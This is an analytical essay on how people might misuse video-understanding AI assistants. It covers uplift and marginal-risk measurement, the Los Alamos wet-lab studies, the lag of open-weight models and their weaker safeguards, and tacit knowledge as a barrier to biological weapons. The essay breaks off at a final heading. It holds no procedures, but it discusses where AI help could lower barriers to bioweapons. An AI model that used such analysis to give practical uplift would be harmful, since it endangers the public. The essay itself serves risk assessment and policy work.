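# Realistic threat models for harm through video-understanding assistants

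## What video-understanding assistants do and what a threat model contains

A video-understanding assistant is an AI system that answers questions or gives advice about recorded or live video. A person can upload a lecture and ask for its main arguments, or point a phone at a broken appliance and ask aloud what is wrong with it. The assistant is built around a vision-language model, which processes images or video frames together with text. Several large developers offer these assistants to the public, sometimes for free.

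Critics of AI have long warned that chatbots could help people do harm, especially by helping them make biological weapons. OpenAI's early tests of this concern used written questions and answers. With video, an assistant might also explain a demonstration, correct a person's hand movements or search footage of a street. Whether this makes a harmful task easier than text-only help already does depends partly on what input the assistant can process and partly on what had been preventing the person from doing it.

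### How an assistant takes in video

An ordinary video has about 25 or 30 frames per second, but assistants usually work from far fewer. By default, the software for Google's Gemini models takes one frame per second, according to Google's developer guide. An encoder then turns each frame into 258 tokens (66 at low resolution), which are the units of data a language model reads. Sound adds 32 tokens per second, and the software inserts a timestamp every second so that users can ask about particular moments. The text of the user's question goes into the same sequence, and the model generates its answer from the whole sequence.

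These numbers also limit how long a video a model can handle. At roughly 300 tokens per second, an hour of footage is a little over a million tokens, about as much as many Gemini models can hold at once. At low resolution, three hours fit in the same space.

The model misses anything that happens between two sampled frames. At one frame per second, a movement that lasts half a second has an even chance of being missed entirely, and Google warns that fast action may lose detail. Small objects can also lose detail, because only 66 tokens represent everything in a frame. A higher sampling rate can't recover what the camera didn't capture. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026) reviews models that interpret footage from cameras worn on the head or chest, the view closest to that of someone working with their hands. In this footage, hands and the objects they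 hold tend to cover the most informative part of the picture, and head turns blur it. The evidence that distinguishes similar actions, such as taking an object and putting it down, is often a brief moment of contact.

Zamani and Ziaeetabar conclude from research published up to July 2026 that models are still better at naming visible objects than at interpreting actions, especially over long activities. They cite results from EgoSchema, a test of questions about long first-person videos, on which the first models tested scored below 33% and people scored about 76%. Those models are now old, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about current ones. But the relative weakness at interpreting actions has persisted, and it matters for any claim that an assistant can judge how well someone performs a procedure.

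The limit of one frame per second is also less strict than it was. On 1 September 2026 Google introduced a mode in which the model decides which stretches of a recording to inspect, at what frame rate, and whether to use the pictures, the sound or a transcript. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) reports that this cuts token use by up to 88% and raises accuracy by up to 7% on standard video benchmarks. The model can return to a few seconds of video and sample them more densely, so it may catch a quick slip of the fingers that would otherwise fall between two frames. Developers could already do this by hand, so the new mode mainly adds convenience and lowers cost.

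Live use is more restrictive. The software has the whole of an uploaded recording and can go back over it, but with a live camera it has only what has arrived so far. The sample code in Google's *Send audio and video streams* captures one still image, sends it, waits a second and repeats, and it sends the sound separately. According to Google's specifications for live sessions, this is unsuitable for fast-changing video such as high-speed sport, and a session with both video and sound fills the model's working space in about two minutes unless the developer turns on a feature that compresses the earlier material. Those specifications predate the newest live model, Gemini 4 Live, and may understate what it can do. The advantage of live use is that advice can arrive while the user still has a chance to act on it.

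### What the public can use in late 2026

Google offers the most. Its developer service accepts uploaded files and links to public YouTube videos, up to ten in one request. Since May 2025, Android and iOS users have been able to share their phone's camera or screen with Gemini Live, the spoken version of the assistant, for free, as Google announced in *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful*. Google released Gemini 4 Live on 2 December 2026. According to the announcement, as reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*, the model starts to reply in 0.39 seconds, and developers can try a preview of "proactive video", in which the assistant follows a camera feed and speaks when the scene changes, without being asked. Glasses with a built-in camera and the same model go on sale on 10 December. For the glasses, Google describes only help that the wearer asks for.

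OpenAI's support for video is more mixed. Its flagship model of September 2026 takes text and images, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists audio and video as unsupported. The newer voice mode in the ChatGPT app has no video either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* directs eligible subscribers who want to share a live camera to the older "Advanced" mode on their phones. OpenAI stores clips from those conversations for 30 days, so a person who used the feature to prepare a crime would leave footage of the preparation with the company.

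According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, which covers only still images, the company's assistant Claude accepts up to 600 images per request on most models and uses only the first frame of an animation. At one frame per second, 600 images would cover ten minutes of video. The cloud company Vercel suggests selecting frames this way for any model that accepts only images, but cautions that the frames don't preserve sound or motion. This loss is real but smaller than it seems, because Gemini's default mode also works from separate stills. For a slow task, in which the state of the equipment matters more than hand movements, a few photographs may work nearly as well as video. Whether an assistant accepts video or only images is therefore a poor guide to risk.

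### Three uses

People point these assistants at three different things, and the possible harms differ accordingly.

One kind of footage is somebody else's demonstration. The user wants to know what happened at a certain moment, why the demonstrator paused, or which step comes next. Doshi and Lučić mention ten-minute how-to guides among the footage that their feature suits, and Google plans to use the feature in "Ask YouTube", where viewers ask questions about the video they are watching. Anyone could already watch the video, and the assistant adds an explanation fitted to the viewer's question.

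Users can also point the camera at their own work. In December 2024 VentureBeat described an OpenAI demonstration in which ChatGPT watched someone brew coffee, told them when to put in the filter and critiqued the result. Google's *Share your camera and screen in Gemini Live conversations* (2025) likewise promised real-time feedback on a skill the user is learning. This is technique critique, or feedback on how a person carries out a physical procedure, based on watching them do it. A film cannot give this feedback, and until recently getting it required a teacher in the room.

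The remaining use is analysing footage of other people, who may not know that anyone is filming or analysing them. The user does not need to learn anything, because the assistant analyses the footage, and any harm falls on the people filmed. Several of the abilities that Doshi and Lučić advertise, such as counting repeated movements and finding one moment in many hours of recording, would be as useful for this purpose as for video editing. Developers do set some limits. For example, Anthropic states that Claude refuses to name people in images.

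Video understanding is separate from video generation, in which a model produces footage instead of interpreting it. Google's Gemini Omni Flash, for example, makes new video from text, images, audio and video, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model*. The usual worry about generated video is that it will deceive viewers, whereas the danger with video understanding is that a user will learn accurate information about a procedure or a person.

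### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who would do harm, how they would do it, what stops them now, and what the assistant would change. Splitting this description into six parts helps because an argument about misuse can sound complete even when half of them are missing. The table shows the parts alongside a harmless case, in which a beginner whose gears shift badly props up a phone and asks an assistant to watch the repair.

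| Part | What it has to state | A beginner repairing a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who acts, and with what skill, money and access | Someone who has never adjusted a gear |
| Aim | What the actor wants to bring about | A bicycle that shifts properly |
| Blocking step | Where the actor now fails or gives up | Working out which part is at fault and when the adjustment is right |
| What video changes | How help that can see gets the actor past that step | The beginner can show a part without knowing its name and hear about a mistake as it happens |
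| Alternatives | What the actor could get without the assistant | Repair videos, a manual, a friend, a bicycle shop |
| Size of the harm | How bad success would be, and for how many people | None from success; a botched repair could injure the rider |

The assistant in this example is capable, and video plausibly makes it more useful than text would, but there is no threat model because nobody is trying to hurt anyone. Adding a bad intention is not enough, because the assistant must also help with whatever is preventing the actor from causing harm. Conscience, lack of access and fear of the consequences stop people who want to wreck a neighbour's bicycle, and a camera changes none of these. The assistant could help with the mechanical work, but a lack of mechanical skill wasn't stopping them.

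The blocking step depends on the use. It may be skill for a person at a workbench, but for someone with a thousand hours of footage it may simply be the labour of watching it all. In that case, the assistant saves time and wages without teaching the user anything.

Counterfactual availability means what a person could obtain without the assistant, from the internet, other software or other people. It is easy to leave out of a threat model, but it often determines how much risk the assistant adds. Researchers call the improvement in a person's performance with an AI system over a stated alternative "uplift", and it can be large or negligible depending on the alternative chosen. For a camera-equipped assistant, the most informative comparison is with the same help in text alone, because the difference shows how much video adds. Evidence that AI helps people in general does not establish that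 difference.

### The Los Alamos hypothesis

On 10 July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, announced a joint study of how AI models could help people with physical laboratory work. The study was an early attempt to fill in the middle of that table for biology. OpenAI (2024) argued that its earlier written tests were a poor measure of skill in a wet lab, where people handle biological or chemical materials. A person may know which measurement an experiment calls for, and may even be able to write out the steps, but still be unable to take it properly with real samples.

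In the announcement, OpenAI also suggested that users could get laboratory help through a camera. GPT-4o, then its newest model, could take in speech and images. A user who did not know all the components of a laboratory setup could "simply show their setup to GPT‑4o" and ask about it, or troubleshoot through the camera without having to put the problem in writing. OpenAI said this could "potentially expedite learning".

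The idea has some force. Describing a fault in writing requires knowing what the parts are called and which details matter, and beginners lack that knowledge. Showing the setup removes the need for it, at least when the fault is visible. The argument is weaker for biological material, because much of what goes wrong with it doesn't show up on a phone camera.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) named the actor and the aim more directly, as non-experts who want to create a biological threat. It noted that existing work had not assessed whether models that handle images and sound could lower the barrier for them. Its researchers said that GPT-4 had given a "mild uplift" in providing relevant information in text-only experiments. For safety, Los Alamos and OpenAI planned to use harmless, standard laboratory tasks as stand-ins for more worrying ones. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos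 to study AI in the lab* reported that the first experiment would use AI to help someone, possibly with no skill in molecular biology, engineer bacteria that produce insulin.

The two partners described the plan somewhat differently. OpenAI wrote that the study would test both experts and novices. Los Alamos National Laboratory mentioned only experts in its account of the experiment, although its stated concern was with non-experts. The difference matters because helping a beginner complete a basic task and helping a trained biologist work faster belong to different threat models.

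Neither announcement specified what the participants using GPT-4o would be compared against. The model also combined vision and voice, so a participant who did better with it might have benefited from the camera, from having both hands free while talking, or from the biology the model had learned in training. Separating these effects would require more groups using the same model, one by text and another by voice with the camera off.

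## Measuring added risk against what is already available

In December 2025, Los Alamos published a pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave five beginners ChatGPT o1 and the internet, gave five others the internet alone, and recorded how far each got with a harmless laboratory task. This comparison tests what a text assistant adds to the internet, although ten people are too few for a firm answer. The participants with ChatGPT typed their questions, so the study doesn't measure what a camera adds to a text assistant.

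### Uplift as a difference between success rates

Uplift is one success rate minus another:

*uplift = success rate with the assistant − success rate with the alternative*

For the added value of video, the alternative is the same assistant with the camera off:

*added value of video = success rate with video help − success rate with text help*

Researchers often divide the two rates instead of subtracting them, which gives a risk ratio. A risk ratio of 1.5 means that people with the assistant succeed one and a half times as often as people without it.

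Suppose 75% of beginners get through one difficult step of a task when an assistant watches them. All figures in this table are invented.

| What the beginner has instead | Success at the step | Uplift from the video assistant, in percentage points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 50% | 25 | 1.50 |
| Text on the internet | 60% | 15 | 1.25 |
| Videos on the internet | 65% | 10 | 1.15 |
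| A text-only assistant | 70% | 5 | 1.07 |
| A human teacher | 90% | −15 | 0.83 |

The assistant is equally good in every row, but a researcher could accurately report a large uplift, a small one or a loss, depending on which row is the baseline. The order of the rows could also change from task to task. For tying a knot, a good film is probably more useful than any amount of typed advice. In practice people combine these sources, so the fair baseline is whatever mixture the actor in the threat model would use. A lone beginner who needs secrecy will rarely have a willing teacher, while a group with money might hire one.

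The baseline can also change during a study. In the Los Alamos pilot, a specialist helped participants in both groups when they got stuck, so the comparison group had some expert help as well as the internet. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy for people without AI, and they warn that this can hide a real effect. If 95% of the comparison group succeed, uplift can't exceed five percentage points, however good the assistant is. They would prefer a task that almost nobody completes without AI, but a task that nobody completes even with AI would be just as uninformative.

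### Five steps at even odds

Most harmful projects that worry biosecurity researchers have many steps, and help with one step does less for the whole project than it seems to. If a person has a 50% chance of completing each step of a hypothetical five-step task, and success at one step does not affect the odds at the next, the chance of finishing is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%.

| Help | Chance of finishing all five steps | Gain over no help, in percentage points |
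|---|---|---|
| None: every step at 50% | 3.1% | – |
| Text help raises one step to 70% | 4.4% | 1.3 |
| Video help raises the same step to 75% | 4.7% | 1.6 |
| Some help raises every step to 60% | 7.8% | 4.7 |

Text help had already raised that step to 70%, so adding video raises the overall chance of success only from 4.4% to 4.7%, or one extra success in every 320 attempts. Compared with no help at all, the video assistant makes success one and a half times as likely. A developer who tested it only against no help would credit it with the whole 1.6 percentage-point increase, when text alone accounts for four-fifths of that.

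The last row shows that modest help at every step can outweigh strong help at one step. This favours text, which can assist with planning, explanation and troubleshooting throughout a project. Video has an advantage only at the steps where something visible goes wrong.

An assistant can raise two people's chances of success by the same proportion but by very different absolute amounts. In a five-step task, raising the chance of success at one step from 50% to 75% multiplies the overall chance by 1.5, whatever the chances at the other four steps. For someone who manages each of those four 10% of the time, the chance of finishing rises from 0.005% to 0.0075%, while for someone who manages each of them 90% of the time, it rises from 33% to 49%. Only the second person has become much more dangerous, although the relative increase is the same for both. If any step is impossible for the person,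 for example because they can't get a necessary material, the chance of finishing is zero with or without the assistant.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, make a similar point about real actors. States and well-funded groups may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a group combines it with specialist staff and good equipment. Chan and colleagues recommend that evaluators report uplift separately for each group of users. The example suggests that the largest absolute gains would go to people who are strong at everything except the one step that the assistant improves.

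The example leaves out second attempts. A person who notices that a step has failed, and can repeat it, succeeds within two tries 75% of the time, which equals the benefit of the video assistant at that step. With a second try at every step, the chance of finishing rises from 3.1% to 23.7%. So an assistant that alerts someone to a visible mistake in time to repeat the step could help more than one that improves their first try. A trial that records only whether people finished on the first attempt would not measure this benefit.

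### The marginal-risk framework

The practice of measuring AI risk against existing alternatives comes largely from a dispute about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces the idea to a policy brief in which Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others called for judging the "marginal risk" of these models, meaning the risk they add to that of closed models or older technology.

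*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a six-step procedure adapted from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst names the threat and the likely actors, describes the risk that exists without the model, and then the defences that exist without it. The analyst then presents evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

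The procedure covers defences much more fully than an account of the attacker alone, and defences can cancel out an improvement in skill. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, a critical control point between a design on a computer and a physical organism. If a supplier's checks stop someone there, better hand technique in later steps won't help them.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biosecurity, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, only insufficient on its own to show added risk. The lack of evidence for added risk in 2024 was partly due to a lack of studies, so it doesn't prove that the risk was small.

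They also assessed two specific cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let non-experts make them easily, and real victims had already suffered. The existence of an older method therefore doesn't show that the added risk is low if most people lacked the skill or patience to use that method.

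The judgement about security flaws is out of date. According to Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. A marginal-risk estimate holds for the models and defences that existed when it was made, so it has to be repeated when either changes.

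Always measuring against the present can also miss risk that builds up across releases. If each new product makes a harmful task 5% more likely to succeed than the product before it, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten such products the chance of success has risen by 63%. An estimate of marginal risk helps decide whether one release makes things worse. Measuring how much AI has added altogether requires a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any assistant existed. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

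### "The information is already public"

The commonest use of marginal risk in this debate is an argument that assistants add little because their answers are already online. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. The information that a harmful task requires is public.
2. A person who wants it can find it, and can tell that it is right, without the assistant.
3. Information is all that the assistant supplies.
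4. The assistant does not increase the number of people who try.

If all four hold, the conclusion follows. How well they hold depends on the use.

Much of the relevant information is already public. Kapoor and colleagues discuss a study showing that language models can produce accurate facts about pathogens capable of causing pandemics, and respond that the same facts are on the internet. Early comparisons supported them. Chan and colleagues cite tests by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, neither of which found that language models gave a statistically significant advantage over the internet in written planning. The argument also applies to recorded demonstrations, since anyone who can show an assistant a video already has the video. It does not apply when an assistant critiques someone's technique, because the nearest alternative is a teacher, and few people planning a crime could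 ask one.

Public information may still be hard to find without the right search terms, and a beginner lacks the knowledge to choose between sources that disagree. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet. Access to the public web was therefore not the same as usable help on those tasks.

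A delay may prevent an attempt by a person with limited time, money or nerve. Defenders of the argument can reply that a determined person will find the material eventually, which is fair for a state laboratory with years to spend. Saving time can also raise the chance of success. In the five-step example, help that only halved the time for each attempt would allow two attempts instead of one, raising the chance of at least one success from 3.1% to 6.2%. This is a bigger gain than the video assistant gave by improving a step. A better reply is that assistants do not always save time. Some users of o1 in the Los Alamos pilot said that its long answers slowed them down.

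The premise that video changes most is that assistants supply only information. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information might not be a major barrier to a biological attack, and that the stronger places to intervene may come later in the process. This is reassuring about text chatbots, but it doesn't necessarily apply to an assistant that watches someone work, because help with carrying out a procedure is aimed at one of those later stages. Only trials can show whether that help is any good. When an assistant analyses footage of other people, it supplies labour more than information. Existing video-analysis software already does some of that work, so the baseline should include it.

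Fake sexual images show that a new method can cause harm even when an older one already exists. But an image generator delivers the finished product, whereas a person who receives advice about a physical task must still do the task. The easy spread of image tools is therefore weak evidence that laboratory help would spread harm in the same way.

Small gains multiply over the number of people who attempt the harmful task, who are a tiny part of all users. Critics of the argument instead multiply the gains over all users, an enormous number. With 1,000 attempts in the five-step example, text help leads to about 44 successes and video help to about 47. With ten attempts, the expected difference is 0.03 successes. The critics' objection is therefore strongest for harms that many people attempt, such as stalking, and for harms so severe that even a small fraction of one expected success is alarming.

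Assistants might also tempt more people to try. If the promise of guidance raised the number of attempts by 10%, and each attempt still had the success rate for text help, there would be about 48 successes instead of 44. That increase is larger than the effect of the camera. Uplift trials can't detect it, because researchers recruit the participants and give them the task. The effect is unmeasured, and attempts could instead fall if people come to fear that developers watch their conversations.

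### Safeguards and downloadable models

The alternatives to a particular assistant include other assistants, which differ in what they will help with. Chan and colleagues list the main safeguards against biological misuse that developers have tried. Some change the model, by keeping sensitive data out of its training or removing hazardous knowledge afterwards. Others control its use, by restricting access or screening what users ask and what the model produces. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can apply all of these and close users' accounts. Kapoor and colleagues note that once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall the copies and by default doesn't see how they are used.

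Capability tests can be hard to apply to malicious use because some are run without the safeguards that users face. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared closed American models with the open-weight Kimi K3, it turned off the closed models' hosted safeguards to measure the most they could do. The public versions have those safeguards on. A malicious user may get more help from a weaker model that answers than from a stronger one that refuses, so the useful comparison is between the help each system would actually give. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American reference models. Its general ability was similar to that of a closed model from December 2025.

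So the hosted assistant with the highest scores may add little risk if its safeguards work, but its developer cannot take credit for safety that a downloadable model will soon undo. How soon depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

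Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI put the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had earlier found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten on tests with private data. One plausible explanation is that some developers train, knowingly or not, on material close to the public questions.

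None of these figures is about video. The closest is Epoch AI's furniture assembly test, in which models reason about 60 photographs from three builds. AI scores on it rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open models about seven months behind. If the rise was steady, a seven-month lag equals about 36 percentage points, so even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability while progress is this fast. Seven months is also a short time to rely on hosted safeguards alone.

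Video support varies among the leading open models. Moonshot AI states that Kimi K3 understands text, images and video, and its instructions for developers include an example with a video file, but these describe the company's hosted service. A contributor on Hugging Face, a site where people download models, proposed code to let the downloadable K3 accept video without sound, which suggests that the original release could not accept video. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, and its download page classes it as a model for images and text. Z.ai's GLM-5 takes only text, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, although it topped an index of open models. A high general score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can process images or video, but a model that accepts images can at least handle selected frames from a video.

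Downloading such a model is also easier than running it. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home graphics card can hold in memory. A user can rent servers, but then a company knows who is paying. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with the services that host their models. Someone who wants to work privately at home has to use a smaller model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best AI systems within a year or less, so that person's realistic alternative to a hosted assistant may be about as capable as the best systems were a year earlier.

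## Tacit knowledge as a barrier to biological weapons

Scholars of past biological weapons programmes say that the main obstacle was usually a lack of skill, particularly tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and which people usually learn by watching, practising and being corrected. If they are right, an assistant that can watch a person's hands might be more dangerous than a chatbot that only gives instructions.

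### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi named the idea in the 1960s. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, quote his summary: "we can know more than we can tell". Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Few riders can explain how they keep their balance, and a beginner given a perfect explanation would still fall off.

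Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, began studying tacit knowledge in the early 1970s by asking how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. He later distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge in his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, and explained them again in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but don't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or don't realise that a learner needs it. Much of what the laser builders had to learn in person was relational. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body has to learn, like the cyclist's balance. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, for example, but Collins holds that it can't judge when a loaf is too imperfect to accept, because that standard is social.

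Collins thinks people could in principle make the first two kinds explicit, but that nobody can yet foresee how to do so for the collective kind. He adds that all three usually occur together and feel the same to the learner. A beginner whose experiment fails therefore can't tell whether the cause was incomplete instructions, poor manual skill or poor judgement.

James Revill and Catherine Jefferson applied this classification to weapons in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (2014). They use "collective" a little differently from Collins, to mean the combined knowledge that specialists from several disciplines develop by working together. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University, describes something similar in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She writes that no single member of a team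 fully possesses this knowledge and that it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An assistant trained on many disciplines might answer some questions that a lone worker would otherwise ask colleagues, but it would not have what a particular team learned from its own project.

### What a camera could record

A camera suits some of this knowledge much better than the rest, as a kitchen shows.

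| Kind | Example | What a camera could record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | A cook always rests the dough but leaves this out of the recipe | The pause, even if the cook never mentions it | The reason for the pause |
| Somatic | Kneading until the dough feels right | The movement, its speed and the look of the dough | Force, stickiness and warmth |
| Collective | A restaurant's shared sense of when a dish is good enough to serve | Who does what, and which plates go back | The standard behind the decision |

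A camera can capture some of the cues that biologists rely on in the laboratory, but not all of them. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives everyday examples from interviews with biologists. They notice that a solution is slightly too cloudy, that a stain is the wrong colour or that a bubble is spoiling a measurement, and a good camera might show any of these. They also adjust the pressure of a thumb by feel, and sometimes smell that a culture has gone bad before it looks wrong. A camera can't detect pressure or smell. It may show the result of pressing too hard, such as a splash, but rough handling can also ruin a sample without any visible sign.

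Even a perfect film of a cyclist can't teach someone to ride without practice. For bodily skills like this, an assistant can at most reduce the number of failed attempts by pointing out visible mistakes. With relational knowledge, the learner may need to hear the missing detail only once.

### From JoVE to Transfyr

Scientists often fail to repeat each other's experiments, partly because some details are never written down. To address this, they have been trying for twenty years to record know-how on video. In 2006 the biologist Moshe Pritsker founded JoVE, the Journal of Visualized Experiments, which publishes films of researchers at work. Tucker (2011), in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?*, reports that sceptics of the bioterrorism threat took the journal as evidence that tacit knowledge was becoming more important. But if the films work, some of this knowledge can reach people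 who never meet the expert. JoVE's films have since been used to test AI models.

The start-up Transfyr, which announced $25 million in funding in August 2026, tries to record everything that happens in its laboratory, rather than only what a filmmaker would choose to show. Zimmer (2026) reported in The New York Times that most of the scientists there wear small cameras on headbands and quietly describe their work into microphones, while three more cameras film each workstation from above. The company also collects equipment logs and the batch numbers of supplies, even boxes of gloves. AI models trained on laboratory work identify the objects and actions and write a description of every few seconds of footage.

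One of Transfyr's visitors was a technician known for getting experiments to work. The recordings showed that she let one reaction run for 120 seconds instead of 90 because she started her timer after the reaction had begun. She didn't know she was doing this, and the extra time turned out to improve the result. This is an extreme form of relational knowledge. Anyone could have written the detail down, but nobody knew about it. A text assistant could not have found it by asking her questions, since she could only have reported what she had noticed.

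The example is good evidence that video can add information to text, but it also shows that this information is hard to use. An assistant that compared her work with the written instructions would have told her to stop after 90 seconds and made her results worse. To learn whether a deviation matters, someone has to compare many recordings with their outcomes, and Transfyr has far more footage and other data than a person with a phone.

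Brian Nosek, an expert on replication at the University of Virginia, told Zimmer that Transfyr still had to show that its system improves science. He suggested recording half of the experiments in 50 laboratories and comparing their progress with that of the rest. Collins was optimistic about molecular biology, where scientists have worked out many of the fundamentals, but doubted that recordings would reveal much in fields where scientists still disagree about which experiments are worth doing. The people in Transfyr's recordings are also trained scientists, so a system that helps a skilled technician find a hidden 30 seconds may be of little use to a beginner who is making many mistakes at once.

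### An argument with few full supporters

The case for worrying about assistants that can see has four premises and a conclusion:

1. **Skill stops more would-be attackers than lack of information does.** Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and technology, reached this view by studying how weapons programmes and laboratories worked in practice. Revill and Jefferson likewise argue that neglecting tacit knowledge distorts estimates of the threat.
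2. **People acquire the skill through demonstration, practice and correction.** Collins found this among laser builders, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that it often takes long periods of work side by side.
3. **Text conveys the skill poorly.** All of these scholars agree, at least about the bodily and collective kinds.
4. **An assistant that sees could convey it.** Olvera lists real-time video feedback among the technologies that might one day replace tacit knowledge, and OpenAI's suggestion that users show GPT-4o their laboratory setup relied on a similar hope.
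5. **Such an assistant therefore lowers the barrier to biological weapons.**

Hardly anyone defends the whole argument, and the scholars who supply its first three premises are mostly sceptical of its conclusion. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI instructions, however detailed, are still only explicit information and don't give the user laboratory skills. In an essay written after July 2025, Vogel acknowledged that AI could be a concern for bioweapons development but called the possibility "distant".

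In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security by treating tacit knowledge as a barrier to biological weapons. They think language models can already put into words the guidance a motivated person needs.

If Brent and McKelvey are right, text is already enough and video adds little. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, a camera can't capture most of what an attacker lacks. Video makes a large difference only if skill is a serious obstacle and a camera can capture a large part of the missing skill.

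### How strong a barrier is skill?

The best evidence for the first premise comes from well-funded programmes that had all the documents they wanted. In one Soviet case described by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the institute that had designed a weapon sent detailed instructions and samples to a production site in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not make it work until some of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years of testing, and the result differed from the original design. Even trained staff with state support needed to work with the designers in person because the documents were not enough.

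*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that the same obstacles held back smaller efforts, including those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. This matters because a programme built for industrial production may be a poor guide to what a small group needs. Secrecy made the obstacles worse, because people who must hide their work can't freely share what they learn. Olvera puts the cult's wealth at about $1 billion, and it employed microbiologists, yet its attempted anthrax attack harmed nobody. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the failure to a lack of experience with the specific work.

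But there are only a few such cases, and each has several possible explanations. In an online comment, a reader who had worked with DNA told Olvera that she exaggerated the skill required and that Aum Shinrikyo had been freakishly incompetent. The comment is weak evidence about laboratory skill, but its second point is hard to dismiss, because a badly run group can fail for reasons that would not affect a better-run one.

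The two sides have also drawn opposite conclusions from studying the same virus. In 2002 American scientists made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and many people feared that terrorists could follow the paper like a recipe. Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* reports that the work succeeded only after the researchers had learned to recognise, by sight and other senses, when one preparation was ready. Others who had the materials and written instructions but not this know-how failed to repeat it. Brent and McKelvey used poliovirus as their test case and concluded that three language models from 2024 gave accurate guidance.

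Both findings can be true, because Brent and McKelvey assessed what the models wrote rather than having a beginner carry it out. Newer models presumably write better guidance, but a beginner can still carry out a correct instruction badly. Vogel's finding is more relevant to video because part of the missing know-how was visual. A beginner would still need someone who knew the right appearance, or a model that had learned it from examples, to tell them what to look for.

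Brent and McKelvey's other main example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who built a bomb without scientific training or a teacher. According to a summary of their paper, *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), he learned from online sources and repeatedly worked through unexpected problems. His case is evidence that complex practical work doesn't always require an apprenticeship, since trial and error can replace a teacher given enough time and persistence.

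Breivik's work was chemistry, however, and the comparison with biology is disputed. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, cite a study of Aum Shinrikyo which suggested that biological weapons take more hands-on knowledge than chemical ones. They doubt that the distinction is so clear, since Polanyi thought that all science relied on tacit knowledge and Collins has found it even in the use of bread machines. Brent and McKelvey reply that Breivik's operations were more complex than ordinary laboratory work with animal viruses. But complexity is a poor measure of tacit knowledge, because a short procedure can depend more on hands-on skill than a long one that is easy to write down. It is also unclear how many people tried something similar and gave up, so one success is weak evidence of the odds.

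### Kits, amateurs and robots

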